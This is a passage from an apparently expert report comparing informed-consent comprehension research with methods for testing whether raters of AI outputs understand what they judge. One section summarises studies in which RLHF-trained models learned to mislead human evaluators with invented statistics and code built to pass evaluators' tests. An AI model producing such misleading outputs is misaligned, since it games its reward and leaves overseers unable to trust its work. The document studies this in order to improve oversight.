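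In teach-back, staff ask people to restate information in their own words, then immediately correct any mistakes. Many of the experts whom Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed accepted a quiz for a large, low-risk biobank but preferred teach-back where staff had time for it. Teach-back can reveal mistakes that a quiz writer never thought of. But it takes a skilled staff member's time for each volunteer, and one interviewee worried that repeated rounds would make people feel put on the spot. People can also restate something fluently without understanding it. A volunteer who says "a computer picks my group" may have learned the phrase a minute earlier and still expect the doctor to step in.

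### Recall, understanding and application

That volunteer can recall a fact about the trial but may not understand it. Understanding it would include being able to explain that the doctor's opinion of which treatment is best doesn't affect the assignment. To apply the point to their own case, the volunteer would also have to see that they may not get the treatment they are hoping for. Multiple-choice questions can test even less than recall, because people only have to recognise the correct answer on the page.

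Minnies and colleagues scored recall and understanding separately. For recall, the mothers picked the answer that matched the consent document. For understanding, they judged statements about their reasons for enrolling and what they would do in particular situations. The two scores correlated at only 0.37. Mothers with more schooling were more likely to do well on recall, but schooling did not predict high scores on understanding. The researchers acknowledge that the two scales overlap, and with eight or nine items each, some of the disagreement between them must be noise. Still, a test of recall may favour people who are used to school tests over others who understand the study equally well.

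Questions about a person's own situation can also expose practical gaps. When asked what to do if the blood test bruised the baby, nearly 88% of the mothers knew not to call the police, but only about two thirds said they should speak to the clinic nurse. Ndebele, Wassenaar and colleagues asked women in Malawi what random assignment, placebos and double-blinding (where neither staff nor participants know who gets which treatment) meant for them personally (*Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations*, 2012). Each interview took 15 to 20 minutes, even though it covered only those three concepts.

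Testing people after a delay also tests their memory. Most of the first biobank donors whom Kasperbauer and colleagues studied answered within six days of consenting, and by then they could have forgotten things they had understood. Raters normally have the output in front of them when they judge it, so they should also have it when an operator tests their understanding. If their ordinary work allows reference books or web searches, the test should too. Otherwise it may exclude people who judge well with those tools.

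### Turning the formats into tests for raters

An operator could adapt each consent format to the paracetamol answer, which wrongly approved a cold-and-flu drink that may also contain paracetamol. The last row of the table adds a planted error.

| Test | Example | What a good reply shows | Can a rater who missed the danger still do well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How well did you understand the answer? | The rater feels confident | Yes |
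| True/false quiz | True or false: the answer advises against the drink | The rater has read that part | Yes |
| State the main claim | What does the answer tell the user to do? | The rater can restate the advice | Yes |
| Predict what would make it false | What would have to be true for this advice to be unsafe? | The rater knows what needs checking | Sometimes, by naming a different danger |
| Explain the choice | Why did you prefer this answer to the other one? | The rater can give a relevant reason | Often, if the reason concerns something else |
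| Find a planted error | Mark any unsafe advice and say why it is unsafe | The rater can catch this kind of error | Only by luck |

Asking for the main claim is a good way to find raters who haven't read the answer or have misread it. If they can't say what the answer recommends, their verdict on its safety is worth little. But a rater can reply perfectly, saying that the user can take two tablets up to four times a day, four hours apart, along with the drink, and still approve the answer without knowing that anything is wrong.

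Asking raters what would make the answer false is closer to their actual job. A useful reply is that the advice is unsafe if the drink contains paracetamol. "If the dose is wrong" would fit almost any medical answer, so the marking guide should require a specific condition that someone could check. Even a good reply shows only that the rater knows what to check. They still have to find out what such drinks contain and reject the answer when they see the ingredient. The question may prompt a check that the rater would have skipped, so the operator should record the rating before asking it.

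A rater's explanation for a choice can reveal that they judged the wrong thing. Suppose a second answer gives the same dose and warns against the drink, but in a brusque tone. A rater who prefers the first answer because it is kinder has ignored a safety problem or failed to see it. If both answers approve the drink, a sensible explanation, such as that one answer states the gap between doses, doesn't show whether the rater noticed the danger. People can also choose for a bad reason and invent a good one afterwards. An explanation is strong evidence that the rater noticed the error only when it identifies the error and the rating agrees with it. Someone who knows the subject has to mark each explanation, so the test is expensive to use often.

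A planted error tests detection directly. A pharmacist could take a sound answer and change the gap between doses from four hours to one, or remove a warning about other products that contain paracetamol. The operator then mixes the altered answers with sound ones and doesn't tell raters how many are wrong. Raters should have to mark the faulty passage and say what is wrong with it, because a simple verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" gives a guesser a 50% chance. (Operators can also mix such items into ordinary work, where they serve as known-answer items.)

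The sound answers let researchers correct for guessing without assuming a value for g. Suppose a rater rejects 80% of the altered answers but also 30% of the sound ones. If the rater rejects answers whose errors they don't recognise as often as they reject sound answers, g is 0.3, and they recognise (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 71%, of the errors. A rater who rejected 80% of both kinds would score zero.

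This estimate applies only to the kinds of error the pharmacist planted. A rater can easily check an altered number against a drug reference, but an answer that approves an unnamed cold-and-flu drink is dangerous only because of an ingredient the answer never mentions. A rater could catch every altered number and still miss the error about the drink. The operator should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes that experts have found in the current model's answers, and report results separately for each kind of error.

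## Reading the results from research participants

On average, about half to three quarters of trial participants understand any one element of what they have agreed to. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, calculated these figures by combining 103 studies found by October 2013. The studies covered 135 groups of people who had joined real trials or enrolled their children. Tam and colleagues left out experiments that tried to improve understanding, so the results describe ordinary practice.

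| What participants had to understand | Average share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
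| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebos | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

The share of participants who understood everything must be lower than most of these figures. If the figures all described a single group, at most the 52.1% who understood randomisation could have understood everything, and some of them would have missed other points.

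In June 2025, PLOS One retracted a newer meta-analysis, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which had put understanding of placebos at 4.8% and of confidentiality at 97.5%. The journal's *Retraction* (2025) cites concerns about possible manipulation of the publication process, which cast doubt on the validity and origin of the results. The confidence interval for placebos, 4.4% to 5.2%, was also remarkably narrow for studies that differed so much. Anyone who finds these figures in later work should disregard them.

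Pietrzykowski and Smilowska judged comprehension to be generally lower than in Tam and colleagues' earlier analysis, though they didn't pool their results. They accepted only studies with an available questionnaire that tested knowledge, and excluded interviews and people's own reports of how well they understood, which left fourteen studies. They pointed out that Tam and colleagues had included interviews, in which a member of the trial's staff might influence the answers.

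This explanation is weak. Tam and colleagues wrote that 79 of their 135 data sets (58.5%) recorded whether the interviewers were investigators in the trial. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska misread this as the share of interviews in which participants could not tell whether the interviewers were investigators. Twelve of the 14 studies in their review also appear in Tam and colleagues' larger analysis, so the review is mostly a small selection from the same evidence. Its lower figures partly reflect which studies it included and what it emphasised. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska write that only a small minority understood randomisation, but at least half the participants did in four of the seven studies they list as testing it.

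### Why some components do worse

Participants more often understand what they are allowed to do than how the study works. The right to leave is familiar, since people leave jobs and cancel appointments. Random assignment has no counterpart in ordinary medical care, where patients expect a doctor to choose their treatment. It can also be unwelcome. Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* that participants could report understanding phrases that describe randomisation well and still dislike some of them, especially those that evoked gambling or luck.

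Guessing probably widens the gap. Someone who doesn't know whether they can leave a trial may guess correctly that they can, but the natural guess about how the trial assigns treatments is that the doctor decides, which is wrong. The form of the question also matters. In the table, the share of participants who understood the risks is about 12 points higher than the share who could name one, perhaps because naming a risk is harder.

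Sometimes staff do not explain the design clearly. *Supporting recruitment into complex trials*, a study within a British trial of a treatment for back pain, found only one recruitment consultation in which staff explicitly mentioned randomisation. It also describes interviews with three patients, one of whom did not know they had joined the trial.

Participants who understand one component of consent may not understand another. Tam and colleagues found that participants in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose, were more likely than other participants to understand the risks and their freedom to withdraw, but less likely to understand the trial's purpose. People with less education were less likely to understand placebos and randomisation, but education made no detectable difference to whether they understood the risks.

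Participants can also understand a study's benefits better than their right to withdraw, the reverse of the usual order. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* tested people who had taken part in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia. Three quarters understood the benefits of taking part, but only 27% knew they could withdraw and 26% knew that the survey was research. In an area affected by conflict, people might reasonably think such a survey is the first step towards receiving aid. Tam and colleagues also found less understanding of voluntariness and withdrawal in low-income countries, and suggest that patients there may be afraid to refuse in case their doctor disapproves.

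### Therapeutic misconception

Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term "therapeutic misconception" in 1982. *When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates' or Subjects' Decision Making* (Dunn and Palmer, 2017) gives the original definition as a participant's mistaken assumption that decisions about their care are made solely for their benefit. In a trial, many of those decisions follow from the study design, which may fix the dose, require tests that the patient's care does not call for, and assign treatment at random.

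The best-known early evidence comes from interviews with 88 psychiatric patients immediately after they had agreed to join a study. According to *Therapeutic Misconception*, a Psychiatric News report on a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, 60% were unaware of random assignment and 44% did not realise they might receive a placebo. Half believed staff would adjust their dose to their clinical needs, and 40% expected those needs to determine which treatment they got. One woman thought only people who might not need medication would get the placebo.

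Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) reported in *False hopes and best data* that even people who showed an understanding of randomisation, placebos and double-blinding often still believed they would receive the treatment most likely to help them. In the lecture, Appelbaum described a college-educated 25-year-old woman who had joined a comparison of two drugs and a placebo. She knew the study's purpose, described all three groups without prompting and said that assignment would be random, so she would have scored highly on most quizzes. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and hoped it wasn't by chance. She then correctly defined "random" as a lottery, wondered aloud whether this study used one, and decided that it did not.

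Lidz and other researchers later attributed the misconception to a difference in how researchers and participants think about a trial. Dunn and Palmer quote their view that researchers see a way to test a treatment, while most participants are thinking about their own medical problems. A participant can then accept each new fact about the trial but misunderstand what it means. A cancer patient quoted in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* knew that a computer would make a random selection, but supposed that staff would enter details of the illness and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate.

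Some researchers first objected that such confusion was to be expected in psychiatric patients. Later studies found it in trials for many other conditions. In 2012, Appelbaum and other researchers tested a ten-item scale on 220 trial participants, and about half showed some therapeutic misconception. Psychiatric News reports that 35% misunderstood how much the research was meant to benefit them, 24.5% how much it would tailor treatment to their individual needs, and 15% its overall purpose.

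Researchers disagree about how common the misconception is, partly because participants' remarks are easy to misread. The psychiatrist Scott Kim argues in Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* that experts often mistake a hope of benefit for a false belief about the trial. In Kim's study, most participants wanted to benefit but understood their odds of being assigned to each group. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* considers whether people who are asked about the purpose of research answer with their own reason for joining. A participant who says "to get better" may be giving a good reason for joining rather than misunderstanding the purpose of the research.

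Researchers also use "therapeutic misconception" for different mistakes. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Horng and Grady's distinction between the misconception and "therapeutic misestimation", in which a participant greatly overestimates the chance of benefit or underestimates the chance of harm. Tam and colleagues defined therapeutic misconception as not realising that success was uncertain, which is closer to misestimation. Someone who knows that a drug may fail, but believes the doctor picked it for them, would clearly have the misconception by Appelbaum's definition but not by Tam's. The 62.4% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how many people avoid the error that Appelbaum described. The interviews leave little doubt that some people make this error, but they do not show how many.

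### How far to trust the averages

For every component, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Tam and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, which allows the true level of understanding to differ from study to study and estimates the average of those levels. The confidence intervals in the table show how precisely the studies estimate that average, but the range to expect in a new trial is much wider. Among the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the share of participants who answered correctly about randomisation ranged from 10% of patients in rheumatology trials in Argentina to 96% of one group of candidates for an HIV vaccine trial in the United States. Tam and colleagues acknowledge advice to describe such varied studies individually, but they pooled the studies to see which characteristics of trials and participants were associated with better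 understanding.

Some of this variation comes from the tests. Studies that used open questions found less understanding of the purpose, voluntariness and freedom to withdraw. All but one of the questionnaires in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested memory, and the other let people look up answers in the consent form. The units can also differ. Swedish cancer patients had a mean score of 96 out of 100 on voluntary participation, which Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report as 96% of patients understanding it, but the same mean could come from a group in which many people got a small part of the answer wrong.

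The delay before testing varied from less than an hour to several years. When tested later, fewer people could name a risk or understood confidentiality, but people can also learn during a trial. Participants interviewed for *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial* said they had a limited understanding of randomisation and placebos at the start, and they explained both more accurately after further information sessions.

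Response rates ranged from 9.3% to 100%. If only a tenth of a trial's participants reply and 75% of those understand randomisation, the share of all participants who understand it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 97.5%, depending on how many of the non-responders do. People who return a questionnaire about a trial have probably taken more interest in it than those who don't, so low response rates are more likely to inflate estimates of understanding than to lower them.

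These problems can't easily explain all of the gap of almost 24 points between freedom to withdraw and randomisation. Smaller differences deserve little weight, especially since different studies tested different components. Freedom to withdraw appeared in 79 sets of results and placebos in only 15.

Tam and colleagues found no significant change in understanding of any component of informed consent over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its maximum, that trials may have become more complex, that investigators may have made too little effort, or that the analysis may have missed a real improvement. A maximum is hard to believe for randomisation, given how well some groups did. A missed improvement is quite possible, because the analysis compared different trials with different patients. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed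 and shorter research informed consent forms*, still put the reading level of consent forms at the eleventh grade, when pupils are about 16 or 17, which supports the suggestion that investigators made too little effort.

### Reporting raters' understanding by component

None of these studies tested people who rate AI outputs, so any lesson for them is an inference. The most useful lesson is that a rating operation should report understanding separately for each component, because an average can hide a serious gap, as it did in the Boston cancer survey. If 95% of raters can use the scale, 90% know when they may skip a task, 85% can restate the answer they are rating and 30% know what their ratings are used for, the average is 75%. An operator who sees only that average may spend money retraining raters to use the scale and miss that most of them don't know what their ratings are used for.

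The results should report separately whether raters understand what their ratings are used for, because trial participants tend to miss this kind of fact. Raters may know which button to press and still think that they are choosing a reply for one user, or that an expert will correct the reply before anyone sees it. In RLHF, their choice instead helps to train a model that will answer many other people. A rater who expects a later correction could reasonably prefer a friendly answer with a dangerous mistake in it.

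The woman who could define "random" is a reason not to ask raters only whether their ratings train a model. A better question would describe a case in which both answers contain a mistake and the rater picks the friendlier one, then ask what happens to that choice. A rater who understands will say that it counts in favour of the friendlier answer, mistake included, when the developer trains the reward model. A rater who says that the developer will fix the mistake first has misunderstood, unless the developer actually does that.

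The percentages from clinical trials cannot predict how many raters would misunderstand the purpose of their work. Patients have an illness and a strong reason to hope that a trial will treat it, while raters have no comparable stake in believing that someone will check their work. Raters who know the purpose may not judge better, either. An operator could test this by explaining the purpose to a randomly chosen half of the raters and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

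## Finding out whether AI raters understand what they rate

Most of the direct evidence on AI raters comes from experiments that examine their choices rather than quiz them on what they have read. Some check whether a rater has any settled judgement behind the rating. Others compare ratings with answers that researchers know to be right or wrong. An operator needs both checks, because a rater can hold a firm opinion of an answer and still be wrong about it.

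### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) borrowed a method from psychology. An experimenter asks people to choose between two things, secretly swaps their choice for the one they rejected, and asks why they chose it. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

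Wu recruited 50 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human feedback. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed the participant one answer on a new page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to write why. In four of the ten cases, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's count 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

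In one comparison, the participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this other answer as specific and accurate.

Some participants who missed a swap still remembered something of their real choice. The 91% of swaps that went undetected include 34.5% of all swaps in which the written reason matched the answer the participant had really chosen. In another 21%, the reason drew on the swapped text, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match with either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said so in the written reason, so anyone who suspected a technical fault and carried on counted as not noticing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire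 afterwards. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional rating platforms often keep both in view.

The swap also came after participants had chosen, so failing to notice it doesn't make the original choice wrong. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, and the rater's own choice enters the training data. Wu didn't test comprehension either. A participant could have understood both answers, found them about equally good and forgotten which one they picked. A more worrying result for the quality of the choices is that Wu's participants agreed with the preferences already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, when coin flips would have agreed about 50% of the time. Many of the pairs were probably close, but a developer who trains on such choices still learns little from each one.

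The experiment is most useful as a warning about raters' explanations. A rater who can justify an answer they rejected can presumably also justify one they chose for no good reason. An operator who asks raters to explain their choices should keep both answers on the screen and disregard any reason that would fit either answer.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

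Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies to an identical message scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they could not think of a stable preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading. In one of these, the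 chatbot had only repeated the user's message, and the rater gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how many ratings overall reflect no opinion. The classification also relied on the researchers' own judgment of what someone could have a view about. A meaningless score does less harm when the output is a greeting than when it is medical advice.

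Their other dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

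Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording. But the rater may not have understood the second prompt. Someone who doesn't know what automatic shutdown prevents could take it for an engineering question about getting more power from a reactor. An inconsistent rating can therefore result from poor comprehension. Asking the rater what each request would lead to might show which explanation is right.

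The headline figure from this work, that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, appears to be too high. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking their majority verdict on whether it was harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, 17 verdicts differed from those of the whole group, and when they drew only from the less consistent half, 11 did. The published figure seems to come from adding 17 and 11, but only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent raters. That is about 11% of verdicts if the analysis covered all 150 prompts. Even 11% may be more than an ordinary dataset would show, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a majority can easily change.

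It is also unclear which raters were judging better. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. But Li and colleagues had varied how harmful the prompts were, so prompts on the same theme could deserve very different scores. By this measure, a rater who gives 90 to everything about self-harm and 20 to everything about money looks more consistent than one who distinguishes a researcher's question about self-harm from a request for a method. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, which may be partly because some of them reacted to the topic without considering the particular request.

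Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, and that the inconsistencies depend on the type of content. They advise operators to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. If a rater scores the same answer very differently the second time, at least one of the scores is unreliable. Matching scores don't establish that the rater understood the answer, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer would also be consistent.

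### False approvals before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks with known answers to test whether people approve correct outputs and reject wrong ones. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases.

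The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts. After a training round, they dropped people who were careless, had low accuracy or simply agreed with the model.

| Task and source of reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
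|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rate of false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming, while the models became barely more correct. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers does not explain the rise.

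The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540 for the other version's, and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs had changed instead. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more coherent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

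The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that people wrote two or three simple tests per program, and had designed the reward to imitate this. One program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's, but was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

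*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) makes a serious criticism of the reading results. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model saw only the start of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate that 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training under these conditions can teach a model to argue well but not to answer correctly.

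Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

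Chandna and colleagues also report the original team's reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions this choice, and that the earlier judges had other sources of information.

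Nobody in this exchange has rerun the human evaluation. The evaluators did have the passages and approved more of the wrong answers, so that finding still holds for the outputs they saw. The criticism weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces such outputs. It applies less to the programming task, where the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. This may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not test this.

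The reading experiment is best understood as a case where the reward contained no information about the truth. A competent developer would avoid this by giving the reward model the passage. A similar problem arises when the people whose ratings train a reward model can't tell whether an answer is right, and a longer extract won't fix that. Wen and colleagues ran an additional experiment that supports this interpretation. When they rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less.

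### Confident wording

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of raters marked errors in the answers, another scored overall quality, and a third judged how assertive each answer was. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

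The raters missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normally worded ones, but Hosking and colleagues found fewer, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Language complexity could have helped the raters, because answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors, but their error estimates hardly changed with complexity.

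Most of these raters were paying attention. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, and raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

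Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters were rewarding tone, because better answers may also sound more assured. The evidence is also weaker because Hosking and colleagues knew their own hypothesis when they labelled the errors. The models date from 2023. Raters may also follow different cues depending on their instructions, and those given to InstructGPT's contractors, for instance, may have favoured hedging.

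### A model of partial understanding

A simple formula shows how much a misleading cue can matter. Suppose that a share u of judgements come from raters who understand the item, and that these are correct with probability a. The remaining raters follow a surface cue such as confident wording, which points to the better answer with probability r. Then

accuracy = u × a + (1 − u) × r

For example, if u = 0.5, a = 0.95 and the cue is right 70% of the time (r = 0.7), accuracy is 0.475 + 0.35 = 0.825. If training reduces r to 0.3, accuracy falls to 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625.

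The raters in this example understand as much after training as they did before. A comprehension test would show that half of them understood both times, even though the accuracy of their ratings fell by 20 points.

There are reasons to expect r to fall. A weak model that writes clumsily may also reason badly, so at first polish is some guide to correctness. RLHF then discourages the mistakes that raters catch and leaves the ones that look right. If every answer becomes equally polished, polish no longer helps raters choose, r is 0.5, and accuracy in the example is 0.725. r falls below 0.5 only if wrong answers look better than right ones more than half the time. This could happen if raters regularly compare a fluent, made-up answer with a correct one that admits some doubt. An overseer who approves an agent's commands because their stated purpose sounds reasonable is relying on a similar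 cue.

Wen and colleagues' worst result would fit an r below 0.5. In the first reading experiment, evaluators gave the right verdict only 41.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than guessing. If a was 0.95, the formula implies that at most about 44% of verdicts came from understanding, even if the cue was misleading in every other case. That limit is slightly too low, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so being unsure about a correct answer counted as an error.

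In the formula, each extra percentage point of u adds a − r percentage points of accuracy. In the example, that is 0.25 points when r is 0.7 and 0.65 points when r is 0.3, so improving raters' understanding through training or assistance raises accuracy more when appearances mislead. But with r at 0.3, about 81% of judgements would have to come from understanding to restore the original accuracy of 0.825.

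### Why more raters may not help

A majority vote corrects only independent mistakes, and raters who follow the same cue make mistakes on the same items. Suppose each rater has a 50% chance of understanding any given item, those who understand it judge it correctly 95% of the time, and the rest follow the cue. When the cue points to the right answer, 97.5% of raters choose correctly, which is the 47.5% who understand the item and judge it correctly plus the 50% who follow the cue. When the cue points to the wrong answer, only the 47.5% choose correctly. Since that is just short of a majority, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

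| Raters per item | Majority correct if r = 0.7 and errors are independent | If r = 0.7 and raters share a cue | If r = 0.3 and errors are independent | If r = 0.3 and raters share a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 96% | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 79% | Over 99% | 52% |

When raters share a cue, the majority's accuracy approaches r as the panel grows, or 30% in the worse case. This changes once u × a exceeds 0.5, because more than half of raters are then right even where the cue misleads. If 60% of judgements came from understanding instead of 50%, the panel of 101 would be right about 95% of the time with r still at 0.3. An operator would therefore gain more from slightly improving the raters' understanding than from hiring a hundred more people who understand no better.

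Disagreement can warn the operator that some raters may be following a misleading cue. When half the raters understand, raters as a whole split almost evenly on the items where the cue misleads, and nearly all agree on the others. The operator could send the split items to an expert instead of accepting a narrow majority. This check stops working when few raters understand. If u is 0.1, about 90% of raters agree on the wrong answer when the cue misleads, and the item looks settled. The check also requires several ratings of the same item, which developers don't always collect.

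Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts preferences they held back from training. This test is unlikely to reveal a shared cue either. Wu trained small reward models on data with some preferences reversed at random. With 10% reversed, the smallest model's accuracy on the held-back preferences fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed, it fell by 4.5 points. With half reversed, choosing among up to 64 answers with the reward model worked no better than choosing at random, yet its scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

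Wu left the held-back preferences unaltered, which made the damage easier to see than it would be in practice. In a real operation, the held-back preferences come from the same raters as the training data. If those raters favour confident answers, a reward model that learns to favour them too will predict the raters' choices well and score highly on the test.

### Measuring reliance on a cue

An operator can estimate how many raters follow a suspected cue, such as confidence, by varying whether it appears in the correct or the incorrect answer. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist could prepare pairs in which one answer is safe and the other contains a dangerous error. The safe answer would be the more confident one in only half the pairs. The two answers should otherwise be as similar as possible, including in length and friendliness.

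Suppose raters choose the safe answer in 97.5% of pairs where it sounds confident, but in only 47.5% of pairs where it sounds hesitant. The 50-point gap estimates the share who followed the tone, so the share who understood, u, is also about 0.5. Dividing 0.475 by 0.5 gives their accuracy, a, as 0.95. Overall accuracy alone can't separate these quantities. Accuracy would also be 82.5% if 87% of raters understood and the cue always misled the others.

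The calculation assumes that raters who understand an item ignore its tone and that everyone else always follows it. But some raters who understand will be swayed a little, and some who don't will guess. The gap is still informative, because a group that judged only the medical content should do about equally well on both sets of pairs. A small gap suggests only that raters aren't relying on the cue the pairs were built to test. They might still be following length, formatting or the number of references, each of which needs its own set of pairs.

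These pairs measure u and a, but r depends on the current model's answers. To estimate r, the operator needs an expert to judge a random sample of real comparisons and record how often the more confident answer is better. The operator should repeat this after each round of training.

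## Simplifying the material to be judged

One way to help people understand a text is to simplify it. In a 1969 trial, hospital employees who read a shorter consent form averaged 67% on a test, compared with 45% for those who read the original. Most later attempts have achieved much less. Simplifying AI outputs also carries a risk that simplifying consent forms does not, because a simpler version may leave out the fault that a rater is supposed to find.

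### How much simpler forms have helped

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomised trials. Twenty-two of them changed the consent form, usually with plainer words, shorter sentences and a new layout. These enhanced forms had the largest pooled effect in the review, a standardised mean difference of 1.73, but only nine of the 22 (41%) significantly improved understanding.

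The standardised mean difference (SMD) allows researchers to combine tests that use different scales:

SMD = (mean score with the new form − mean score with the old form) / standard deviation of individual scores

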